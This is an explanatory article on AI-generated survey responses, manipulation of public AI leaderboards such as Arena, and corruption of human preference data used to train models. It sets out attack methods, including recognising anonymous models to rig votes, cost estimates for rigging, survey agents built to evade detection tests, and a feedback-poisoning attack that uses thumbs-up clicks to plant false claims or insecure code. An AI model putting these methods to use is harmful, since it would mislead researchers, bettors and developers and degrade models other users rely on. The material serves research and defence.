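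The lowest estimate comes from a study that Prolific funded and posted in April 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes its results. The researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies, and fewer than 1% contained text that probably wasn't written by a person. On MTurk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses.

Prolific's own authenticity checker made these judgments. In a trial, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But a checker that wrongly flags slightly under 1% of people would often flag nobody in a sample of 124, so the few responses it flagged outside MTurk could all be false alarms. Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the study's claims because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the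 checker. He also pointed to the company's financial interest in the result.

The flagged responses were often inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, they did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, concludes that the flagged responses probably came from the simple scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades. In that case, even 16% overestimates language-model use on MTurk.

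MTurk's rate was 16% in one study, 41% in another and 83.7% in a third. A likely explanation is that the studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin looked for participants who clicked through the survey and pasted in a few paragraphs from ChatGPT, whereas Gordon was mainly concerned with agents that complete whole surveys. MTurk's population may also have changed, since the studies took place months apart. The samples are too large for chance to explain the differences, and stricter recruitment can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest figures, because the Prolific-funded study and Xu and Malkin both accepted only participants with high approval ratings.

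In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on one page of a survey. Some answers in the pilot had clearly come from a language model, but the 45% does not show how many, because people also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up a word. In Xu and Malkin's main analysis, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, and the researchers did not consider one instance alone suspicious.

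For their main study, the same team blocked pasting and added several checks. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. A score for bot-like behaviour flagged 2.7%, and 1.6% included an irrelevant word that appeared only in hidden text. Two CAPTCHA tests stopped a further 0.2%. Together, these measures flagged at most about 9% of participants, a fifth of the pilot's figure. The measures overlapped very little where the researchers compared them. Only two of the 16 people who repeated the hidden word had a suspicious behaviour score. The measures also missed some cases, since a few participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

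| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one answer that AI seemed to have helped write | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% to 20% |
| Prolific-funded study | Responses flagged by Prolific's checker | About 16% | Under 1% |
| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | People who copied or pasted anything on one page | Not tested | 45% (Prolific) |
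| Rilla and colleagues, main study | People who tried to copy or paste when it was blocked | Not tested | 4.7% (Prolific) |

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied a Prolific sample from 2024. According to Westwood's article, 34.3% of that sample said they used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that come from AI, since someone who uses it occasionally counts as much as someone who always does. Admissions also depend on the question. When Xu and Malkin asked 150 Prolific participants whether they had used AI in the survey they were just finishing, all said no, although the researchers had promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

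The evidence suggests that AI agents complete at most a few percent of responses to ordinary surveys on well-run platforms. The share of people who use AI to help with a written answer is probably higher, but no study has measured it well. Neither estimate applies to surveys that anyone can open through a public link.

Gurr, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, describe an open online questionnaire on foot care in Western Australia. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Many had typical AI phrasing or American spelling, and groups of ten in a row followed the same format. Others were harder to identify because they came from local internet addresses and gave correct local postcodes.

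The likely motive was a gift voucher worth 20 Australian dollars for people who completed all three rounds of the survey. The team had budgeted for 50 vouchers, but paying more than 2,300 respondents would have cost about 46,000 dollars. Gurr and colleagues closed the survey, and two investigators separately sorted the responses by hand. They had no confirmed AI answers to check their judgments against, but the sudden jump in responses leaves little doubt that most were not genuine.

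Estimates of survey fraud are much higher than most estimates of AI use, but they include fraud that doesn't involve AI. NORC, an American research organisation, summarised a January 2026 presentation which claimed that 40% of interviews in nonprobability samples, whose members are not chosen at random, were probably fraudulent in 2025. The presenters attributed most of this to click farms, where low-paid workers operate rows of devices, and NORC described AI fraud as perhaps still in its infancy. Westwood cites a similar figure of 31% from the data-quality company Research Defender, and adds that it does not refer specifically to AI.

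### What it costs to go undetected

Commercial agents sometimes refuse to take surveys. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their drone questionnaire, 90 times each. Google's Gemini agent refused every time because the consent form asked for authentic human responses. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 35 of its 90 runs and Perplexity's completed 28. When the survey explicitly asked for answers without AI help, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed seven runs. Both agents also usually said they were AI when a question asked. These refusals don't show how an agent would respond to more insistent instructions, and Zhang and colleagues did get commercial agents to finish their survey. But the refusals may help explain why a tired participant would still find it easier to paste a question into a chatbot than to use an agent.

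One agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues completely avoided detection. Its designer knew all the tests and could try the agent on the survey repeatedly before the final run. The agent passed four of the five effective tests every time. The designer did not try to get past the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because this would have broken the terms of use of web browsers. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey. Participants earned $1, so running the agent would have lost more than $5 each time.

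Westwood's estimate is far lower, at about $0.05 for a survey that pays $1.50. His figure is for a typical survey, while the $6.23 agent had to get past tests of how it typed as well as what it answered. Fraudsters will look for surveys without such tests, so the lower figure may be closer to what they would pay on a poorly protected platform.

The more expensive agent may also become cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, its $6.23 cost would fall to $1 in about eight and a half months and to $0.48 in a year.

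Survey agents may not follow this trend. Benchmark questions stay the same every year, but researchers can change their tests. The undetected agent depended on detailed knowledge of the tests, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary them. Each change could force the designer to do more work, which the $6.23 running cost does not include. An agent also has to read and respond to many pages in one survey, so its cost depends on the number of steps as well as the price of each. But this designer was trying to avoid detection, not to save money, and someone who cared about profit might find a cheaper way to do the same thing, even without better models.

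The comparison with survey pay also matters only for people who want the pay. Reversing the result of any one of Westwood's seven polls would have taken at most 52 answers, which would cost about $324 at $6.23 each. A political campaign or a foreign government could easily afford that, but getting the answers into the poll would be much harder. If a panel invites 2% of its members to each poll, an attacker would need about 2,600 accounts to expect 52 invitations. Cheaper models don't make those accounts easier to get, so a poll's security may depend more on how carefully the panel checks who its members are than on the price of models.

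## Can public votes still rank AI models?

Anyone can vote on public comparison sites for AI models, so these sites have no panel of known members. The best known is Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors ask a question and compare answers from two unnamed models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that visitors can continue the conversation before they vote. They can choose a winner, call a tie or press a button marked "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

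Arena scores the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score for each competitor. If models i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that a voter prefers i is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Arena chooses the scores that make the votes it received most probable. It counts a tie as half a win for each model (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A model that scores 0.5 more than its opponent should win 62% of the votes between them, excluding ties. The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning and a 10-point lead means 51.4%.

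### Why interactions set the cost of rigging

Arena hides the models' names to keep visitors from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this protection in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They trained simple programs to recognise a model by the words in its answers. With well-chosen questions, the programs were right more than 95% of the time. Someone with such a program can vote for a chosen model whenever it appears.

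The researchers simulated this attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the second-placed model, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to first place took 696 false votes. The attacker needed about 45,000 interactions to cast them, counting every question put to the site, whether or not a vote followed.

An attacker wastes most interactions because Arena chooses which models answer. If a site draws two of 129 models at random, any one model appears in about one battle in 65. The attacker then needs about 65 questions for each useful vote, or roughly 45,000 questions for 696 votes.

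Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = a × N/m + c × N + D

where N is the number of interactions, m is how many the site allows per account, a is the price of an account, c is the cost of each interaction and D is the one-time cost of a program that recognises the target. D was only about $440 in their tests, and on an undefended site it would be almost the whole cost.

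Defences raise the other two terms, which both grow with N. If a site allowed 100 interactions per account, the attacker would need 450 accounts for 45,000 interactions, but only seven if the limit applied only to the 696 votes. The researchers estimate that rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 per interaction, because the attacker would have to retrain the program for each new question. That would add about $99,000 for 45,000 interactions, compared with about $1,500 for 696.

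A real attack might need fewer interactions than the simulation did. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows it to show new and leading models more often than others. If the target appeared three times as often, 696 votes would take about 15,000 interactions. Developers would also recognise their own model's answers more easily than outsiders would.

Models near the bottom of the leaderboard usually have fewer votes, which makes them easier to move. In the simulation, moving the last-placed model up four places took 381 votes, while moving the fifth-placed model up to first took 3,127.

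### Votes between other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed how an attacker can use the battles that this attack wastes. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also shift the score of a third. Suppose the target has often beaten model B. A vote for B over model C raises B's score, which makes the target's earlier wins over B count for more and raises the target's score slightly. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use almost every battle.

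Min and colleagues report that this method can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes. But in their main simulations, 20,000 rigged votes raised six models, whose average starting rank was 92nd, by about 10 places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. At roughly 2,000 votes per place, a few hundred are probably enough only to overtake a close neighbour.

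Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 696 votes in the other study. The closer comparison is with its 45,000 interactions. The models they targeted were also far from the top, and the results don't show that 20,000 votes would win first place. Still, the targets gained five or six places even when they appeared in none of the new battles, and 100,000 simultaneous votes from ordinary users reduced the gain only slightly.

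### Why a handful of votes can decide first place

Rankings can be fragile even if nobody attacks them. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing only two put GPT-4-1106-preview in first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

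Surprising results pull hardest on a model's score. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull is proportional to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning and loses, the pull is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

However, two votes could decide first place only because the leaders were nearly tied. Suppose two models are one point apart on the published scale and voters choose between them 10,000 times. The better one should win about 5,014 times, and reversing 15 votes would make it lose. If the models were 100 points apart, the better one should win about 6,401 times, and making it lose would take 1,402 reversals.

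The researchers ran the same check on other sets of comparisons, including basketball results.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

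Basketball rankings were also fragile, so careless or dishonest voters can't fully explain the fragility. MT-bench, the most robust of these rankings, uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so a near tie at the top is less likely.

Chance alone can produce gaps of several points. In a 2025 reply to critics, Arena discussed two entries of the same model that had scored 1069 and 1054. Arena noted that their margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within normal statistical noise. A reader who saw the same scores and margins for two rival models could not tell which was better.

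Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested what happens when votes change or new ones arrive. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the top model by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. The earlier study needed only two removals, so these figures are upper limits, and a better search might find smaller ones. Nine additions were enough even when each new vote had to go to the model with the higher score, so a few believable votes could change the leader.

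These are worst cases, because the researchers could pick the most influential votes from the whole dataset. When they chose votes at random, the overall order barely changed. An attacker on Arena can't choose which models appear, which helps explain why the rigging simulations needed far more than nine votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted a new order only if it was clear of the margins of error. This took about 13 times as many changes to the votes on average. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied are therefore harder to mislead.

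### How many false votes a ranking can withstand

Ordinary margins of error assume that every vote is genuine. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, instead calculate how many false votes would be needed to explain away one model's lead over another. They imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the leading model in every battle. If the model is no better than its rival, the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich from genuine votes. The number of forged votes that the lead can withstand is

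B = (log K − log(1/α))/c, rounded down

where K is the gambler's money, α is the accepted risk of a false claim, such as 5%, and c is the most that one forged vote can add to log K. The top of the fraction is the evidence left over after the lead has passed an ordinary statistical test.

If a model wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes and 1,000 of those wins are forged, the genuine votes are tied. No method can therefore guarantee that this lead would survive much more than 1,000 forged votes, and Khosravi and Huo's method gets close to that limit as votes accumulate. Reversing a genuine vote shrinks a lead about twice as much as adding a forged one, so a lead can withstand only about half as many reversals.

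Khosravi and Huo applied the method to four pairs of models, using 1.8 million Arena votes cast up to August 2024. The lead could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes when the models were well separated, but only about 200 for the closest pair. When they required the guarantee to hold for every pair on the leaderboard at once, they could not establish whether OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better, even assuming every vote was genuine.

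They also simulated attacks that used a burst of forged votes to promote a slightly worse model. After 100 forged votes, a standard confidence interval supported the wrong ranking 40% of the time. After 400, it did so every time, while the new method's error rate stayed at about 1%.

Public votes can therefore still show that one model is clearly better than another, even if someone has added several hundred false votes. They are much less reliable for deciding which of two close rivals ranks first, which is often what headlines report.

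### The platform's defences

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, it already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. By the time they published their paper, Arena was adding reCAPTCHA and a login system. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena names Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many fake accounts, as a particular concern.

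Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. The site also publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can check the calculation, but the code does not show whether the votes are genuine. Other rules cover selective private testing by developers, which can distort rankings without false votes.

A site can also compare each visitor's choices with those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that this exposes attackers who vote at random when their target model isn't in the battle. An attacker can avoid detection by voting according to the public leaderboard in those battles. The site could respond by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for visitors whose votes match the alterations, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate.

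Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. Even at the strictest setting, their attack still moved a model up six or seven places. Such a filter also discards genuine upsets, which may be the first sign that a model's score is wrong. They also found that their program could recognise models from answers to questions it had not seen in training. Rejecting repeated questions may therefore add much less than $2.20 per interaction to an attacker's costs.

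Checks can also remove a large share of the votes on a small site. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days during a research conference. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers, and they excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed the checks. The 23% that failed is not an estimate of fraud, because many of those votes could easily have come from hasty visitors.

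### Has anyone rigged the leaderboard for money?

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful attack could look like ordinary voting.

Later that year, a Reddit user claimed to have rigged votes on the site and made money by betting on the result. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the false votes counted, changed the ranking or decided a bet.

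In January 2025, Mousterou posted that people on the prediction market Polymarket were betting on which company would top the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the end of the month. Gemini was the favourite at 83%. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi settle "best AI model" contracts by which model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time. Struct's *will meituan have the best ai model at the end of january* lists a market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, with $1.97 million in trading.

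These contracts give people a reason to rig votes. A bettor needs to change only one position in the ranking and knows exactly when it matters, so a sudden burst of votes suits the purpose. But the possible profit is much smaller than the trading volume, because a bettor can win only what others are willing to stake, and a large bet changes the odds.

No evidence from 2026 has emerged that anyone rigged Arena to win a bet, but outsiders have had little chance to look for it. Two papers written in late 2026, one by Khosravi and Huo and the other by Chen and colleagues, used a public file of votes that ends in August 2024, before the Reddit user's claim. In its older policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. In its current policy, Arena commits only to sharing portions of its data from time to time.

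### Genuine voters become harder to please

A change in how people vote can also have an innocent cause. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", but the share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

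New voters were only part of the reason. The researchers used network addresses to follow 24,508 voters for at least a month each, and these voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived in 2024 were more critical from their first vote than those who arrived in 2023. Better models had probably raised everyone's expectations. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because the models were improving too.

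Users' rising standards did not affect which model they preferred. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner. A leaderboard based on these choices is therefore fairly safe from this shift. Satisfaction scores and thumbs-down clicks, which developers also use to train models, are more vulnerable because users judge each answer on its own. If a chatbot's approval falls for several months, the cause could be a worse product, a campaign of false complaints or more demanding users.

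Comparing the product with others that have not changed can help separate these causes. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change in other models' pairs, the average rise shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer whose ratings fall much faster than those of unchanged rivals has good reason to look for a fault or for false votes.

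## What do false judgments do to the data that trains AI models?

False votes in training data can change the answers a model gives to everyone, whereas false votes on a leaderboard can misrank a model but don't change it. How much the answers change depends on how the developer uses preferences in training, and on whether the false votes are scattered or all favour the same thing.

### From a choice to a changed model

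OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a question, the company rates them using reward signals, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely and the others less likely.

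No simple formula can rate how helpful an answer is, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Training adjusts its scores to fit the recorded choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses to rank models. If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose the first. Training on a record in which somebody chose the second moves the two scores closer together.

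The finished reward model can score answers that no person has judged, which lets a developer train on far more answers than people could read. It also spreads any mistake in the records to new questions. Developers usually limit the damage by subtracting a penalty when the main model drifts too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of this penalty, training that runs to its ideal end point multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

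exp(difference in reward/β)

With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.24 multiplies these odds by about 11. A slight bias in the reward model can therefore become a strong bias in the trained model, although real training usually stops before this end point.

Other methods train directly on the preferences, without a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

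where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and r is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Only the difference between them counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

DPO needs pairs of answers, but a click on a thumbs-up button rates only one answer. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), can use such clicks. It raises the probability of answers that received a thumbs-up and lowers the probability of those that received a thumbs-down.

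### Paid raters who pass the work to AI

Developers pay people to write example answers and to choose between answers. Someone paid a fixed amount per task can earn more per hour by having a chatbot do the work.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to measure this. Around 1 June 2023 they paid workers on MTurk a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is tiring for people and easy for ChatGPT. A study done before ChatGPT existed had given MTurk workers the same abstracts, so the researchers could train a detector on summaries that people had certainly written.

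The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic. With a much stricter threshold, it still flagged 15 (33%). Keystroke records supported the result, since the detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But with so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 61%.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of workers used a language model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). To test whether they could prevent this, they then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three wordings of the request with three ways of presenting the abstract. The table shows the estimated share of AI use in each version.

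| Request to workers | Normal text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with a technical obstacle cut AI use by almost half, but about one worker in six still used it. The polite hint that workers should use their own words had no clear effect. Such technical obstacles have probably become less effective since 2023, because current chatbots can read images and some tools work without copying and pasting.

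When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whose timing or pasted text gave strong evidence of AI use admitted it. Obstacles to AI use can also make the remaining cases harder to find, because a researcher who blocks pasting can no longer use pasted text as evidence.

Workers who used AI may even do better on quality checks. The summaries that the detector flagged kept 40% of the important keywords from the abstract, compared with 31% for the others, but they resembled each other much more closely. A developer who scored each summary separately would see better work and might miss the loss of variety. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the version of the study published in 2025, adds that workers who admitted using AI finished in 22% less time.

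These figures apply most directly to example answers, because the workers wrote text and none of them chose between two answers from an AI model. For short answers, clicking at random is quicker than consulting a chatbot, so a careless rater has little reason to use one. For two long answers about tax law or computer code, a chatbot could save a lot of reading, and the only record of the rater's work would be a click. The 2025 paper predicts that workers will use AI for multiple-choice tasks too, but it did not measure this.

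Researchers who use crowdsourcing have noticed the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had collected evaluations of model outputs and 38 had collected training data, both of which directly affect AI models.

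Of the 100 researchers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, and the other 56 may also have had AI answers in their data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% reported AI answers, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at recognising such answers.

Most of the 44 identified AI use by signs that prove little on their own, such as an AI-like writing style (mentioned by 28) and unusually fast completion (also 28). Nine said workers had told them about using AI. When they suspected AI use, 25 excluded the answers, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment. If those data later train a model, its developer has no way to tell which answers came from AI.

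Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 of them had taken precautions, most commonly warnings and attention checks. Westwood's survey agent passed almost every attention check, though. Ten had expected AI use but taken no precautions, and half of those were unsure what to do. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

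### Random mistakes and a machine's consistent taste

A model can learn from imperfect judgments if the mistakes are random. Suppose a share P of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share ε of the recorded choices are the wrong way round. The share of records that favour A is then

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If 75% of people prefer A and 10% of the records are wrong, 70% of the records show a preference for A. A would keep its majority until half the records were wrong. Raters who click without reading are right half the time by chance, so if 20% of raters clicked at random, 10% of the records would be wrong.

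Random mistakes mainly make training less efficient. If 10% of records are reversed, a developer needs about 56% more comparisons to learn which of two closely matched answers people prefer. Random mistakes also make strong preferences look weaker. If 99% of people prefer that a model refuse to give instructions for making a poison, the same error rate means that only 89% of records favour the refusal. In a reward model trained on those records, the refusal's lead in score falls from 4.6 to 2.1, so another reward signal that favours the instructions could more easily outweigh it.

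Raters who consult a chatbot do not make random mistakes. Let Q be the probability that the chatbot picks A, and let ε now be the share of judgments that come from it. The share of records that favour A is

(1 − ε)P + εQ

Suppose 45% of people prefer A to B, while the chatbot picks A 80% of the time. If the chatbot supplies 20% of the judgments, A wins 52% of the records even though most people prefer B.

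| People who prefer A | Records favouring A with 10% reversed at random | Records favouring A with 20% from a chatbot that picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 40% |
| 45% | 46% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 70% | 76% |
| 99% | 89% | 95% |

The chatbot reverses only the close contest. If it picks the less popular answer 80% of the time (Q = 0.8), it must supply just over 14% of the judgments to give a majority to an answer that 45% of people prefer, but 40% of the judgments to do the same for an answer that 30% prefer. Most people would still get the answer they wanted on questions where opinion is clear.

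The 50% row may matter more in practice. Suppose people do not care whether an answer ends with a cheerful summary, but 20% of raters submit the choice of a chatbot that picks the answer with the summary 80% of the time. The summary then wins 56% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them gives it a bonus of 0.24. By the earlier formula, with β = 0.1, training could raise the share of answers that end this way from 50% to about 92%.

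As with star ratings, collecting more data does not remove this bias. Comparing raters can also fail to reveal it, because two people who consult the same chatbot will often agree. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality may then trust them more than two people who honestly disagree.

Models have consistent preferences, including for their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and that capability could make the bias worse. Better chatbots may therefore not solve the problem.

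This bias would do most harm when raters use a chatbot to compare its own answers with another model's. If a developer pays people to compare its model with a popular rival, and some of them use the rival to choose, the records will favour the rival. Training on those records would push the developer's model to imitate the rival. Self-preference should matter less when both answers come from the same model, though other biases, such as a preference for long or formal answers, would remain.

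### Why openly used AI feedback is easier to correct

Many developers deliberately ask AI models to judge answers because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. The resulting labels can contain the same biases. But these developers choose the model, write its instructions and know which labels it produced. They can have people judge some of the same pairs of answers, measure the difference and decide how much weight to give each source.

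Velutharambath and colleagues used AI this way to analyse written comments in their survey. Two researchers first read the comments and found 26 themes. A language model then did the same task separately, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions by hand. They added two themes they had missed and merged the many near-duplicates. If a research assistant had secretly had the model read the comments, nobody would have known to look for the duplicates.

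Hidden AI use also spoils the human judgments that developers need to check an AI judge. Suppose an AI judge agrees with real people on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the supposedly human labels come from the same AI judge. The measured agreement would be 0.7 × 70% + 30%, or 79%. The developer would overestimate the judge and might then replace more of the human raters with it. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that anyone content with AI answers could get them more cheaply by asking a model directly.

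Training methods can correct for some kinds of error. One approach builds the expected error rate into the formula. Instead of assuming that the reward scores predict the recorded choices exactly, it assumes that

probability that the record favours A = ε + (1 − 2ε) × probability that people prefer A

If A wins 70% of its comparisons and ε is set to 10%, the reward model estimates that 75% of people prefer A. The correction also limits the influence of individual mistakes. For example, if the reward model assigns a 99% probability that people prefer a refusal, a record with the opposite judgment has an influence of 0.99 on the scores in ordinary training. With the correction, its influence is about 0.07, because the record is treated as more likely to be a mistake than a real preference.

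The method assumes that the developer knows the error rate, that the rate is the same for every pair, and that mistakes don't depend on what the answers contain. The last assumption fails when a chatbot making the judgments favours certain kinds of answers. In the example where 45% of people preferred A but 52% of the records favoured it, the correction would raise the estimate to 52.5%, slightly further from the true figure.

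A developer who knew which chatbot the raters used could run it on every pair to estimate Q, then solve the other formula for P. That gives (0.52 − 0.2 × 0.8)/0.8 = 0.45, the correct figure. But the developer would also need to know how many judgments came from the chatbot, and workers seldom admit to using one.

### Can users teach a model something false?

A rater who uses a chatbot to finish sooner doesn't care what the model learns, but a user who deliberately gives false feedback does. Giving such feedback is called feedback poisoning. It seems hard at first because ordinary users can't write the chatbot's answers and control only the questions they ask and the feedback they give.

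*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may start to repeat the false statement to other users who ask about the subject.

The random choice matters because a click can reinforce only what the model has written. The attacker therefore needs the model to write the false statement sometimes, but not always, because rewarding what it already does every time would teach it very little. Hillel and colleagues tested this step on OpenAI's GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 465 conversations to give the statement 200 thumbs-up clicks, far fewer than the 45,000 interactions in the simulated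 attack on Arena.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with seven billion parameters, rather than GPT-5, and cross-checked the results on another model of about the same size. They simulated the feedback logs instead of collecting clicks from a live product. In most experiments, they trained the model with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset.

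The researchers tried to teach the model details about invented animals, false financial news and an insecure way of writing code that doesn't check a website's identity. They also tested a more powerful attacker who could put false examples directly into the training data. Ordinary users don't have that access, so this test shows the most that such training could achieve. The table shows how often the trained model chose or produced what the attacker wanted.

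| Attacker's access | Target | Choosing between given answers | Writing an answer freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to training data | False claims | 97% | 93% |
| Questions and clicks only | Invented animal | 51% to 65% | No lasting effect |
| Questions and clicks only | False financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Questions and clicks only | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time before training and between 51% and 65% afterward, which is a large rise. The 81% for financial news is less impressive, because this small model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time before training.

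The results for ordinary users were much weaker on open questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots. The model reverted to its original knowledge about animals and financial news even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. When the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, the model made the false claims in 16% of its answers. An attacker is unlikely to supply half the feedback for a popular product.

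The insecure code is the more worrying result, because it appeared in 60% of freely written solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. The model's training data probably already included plenty of real code with this shortcut. An attacker might therefore achieve more by reinforcing a model's existing bad habit than by trying to teach it an invented fact.

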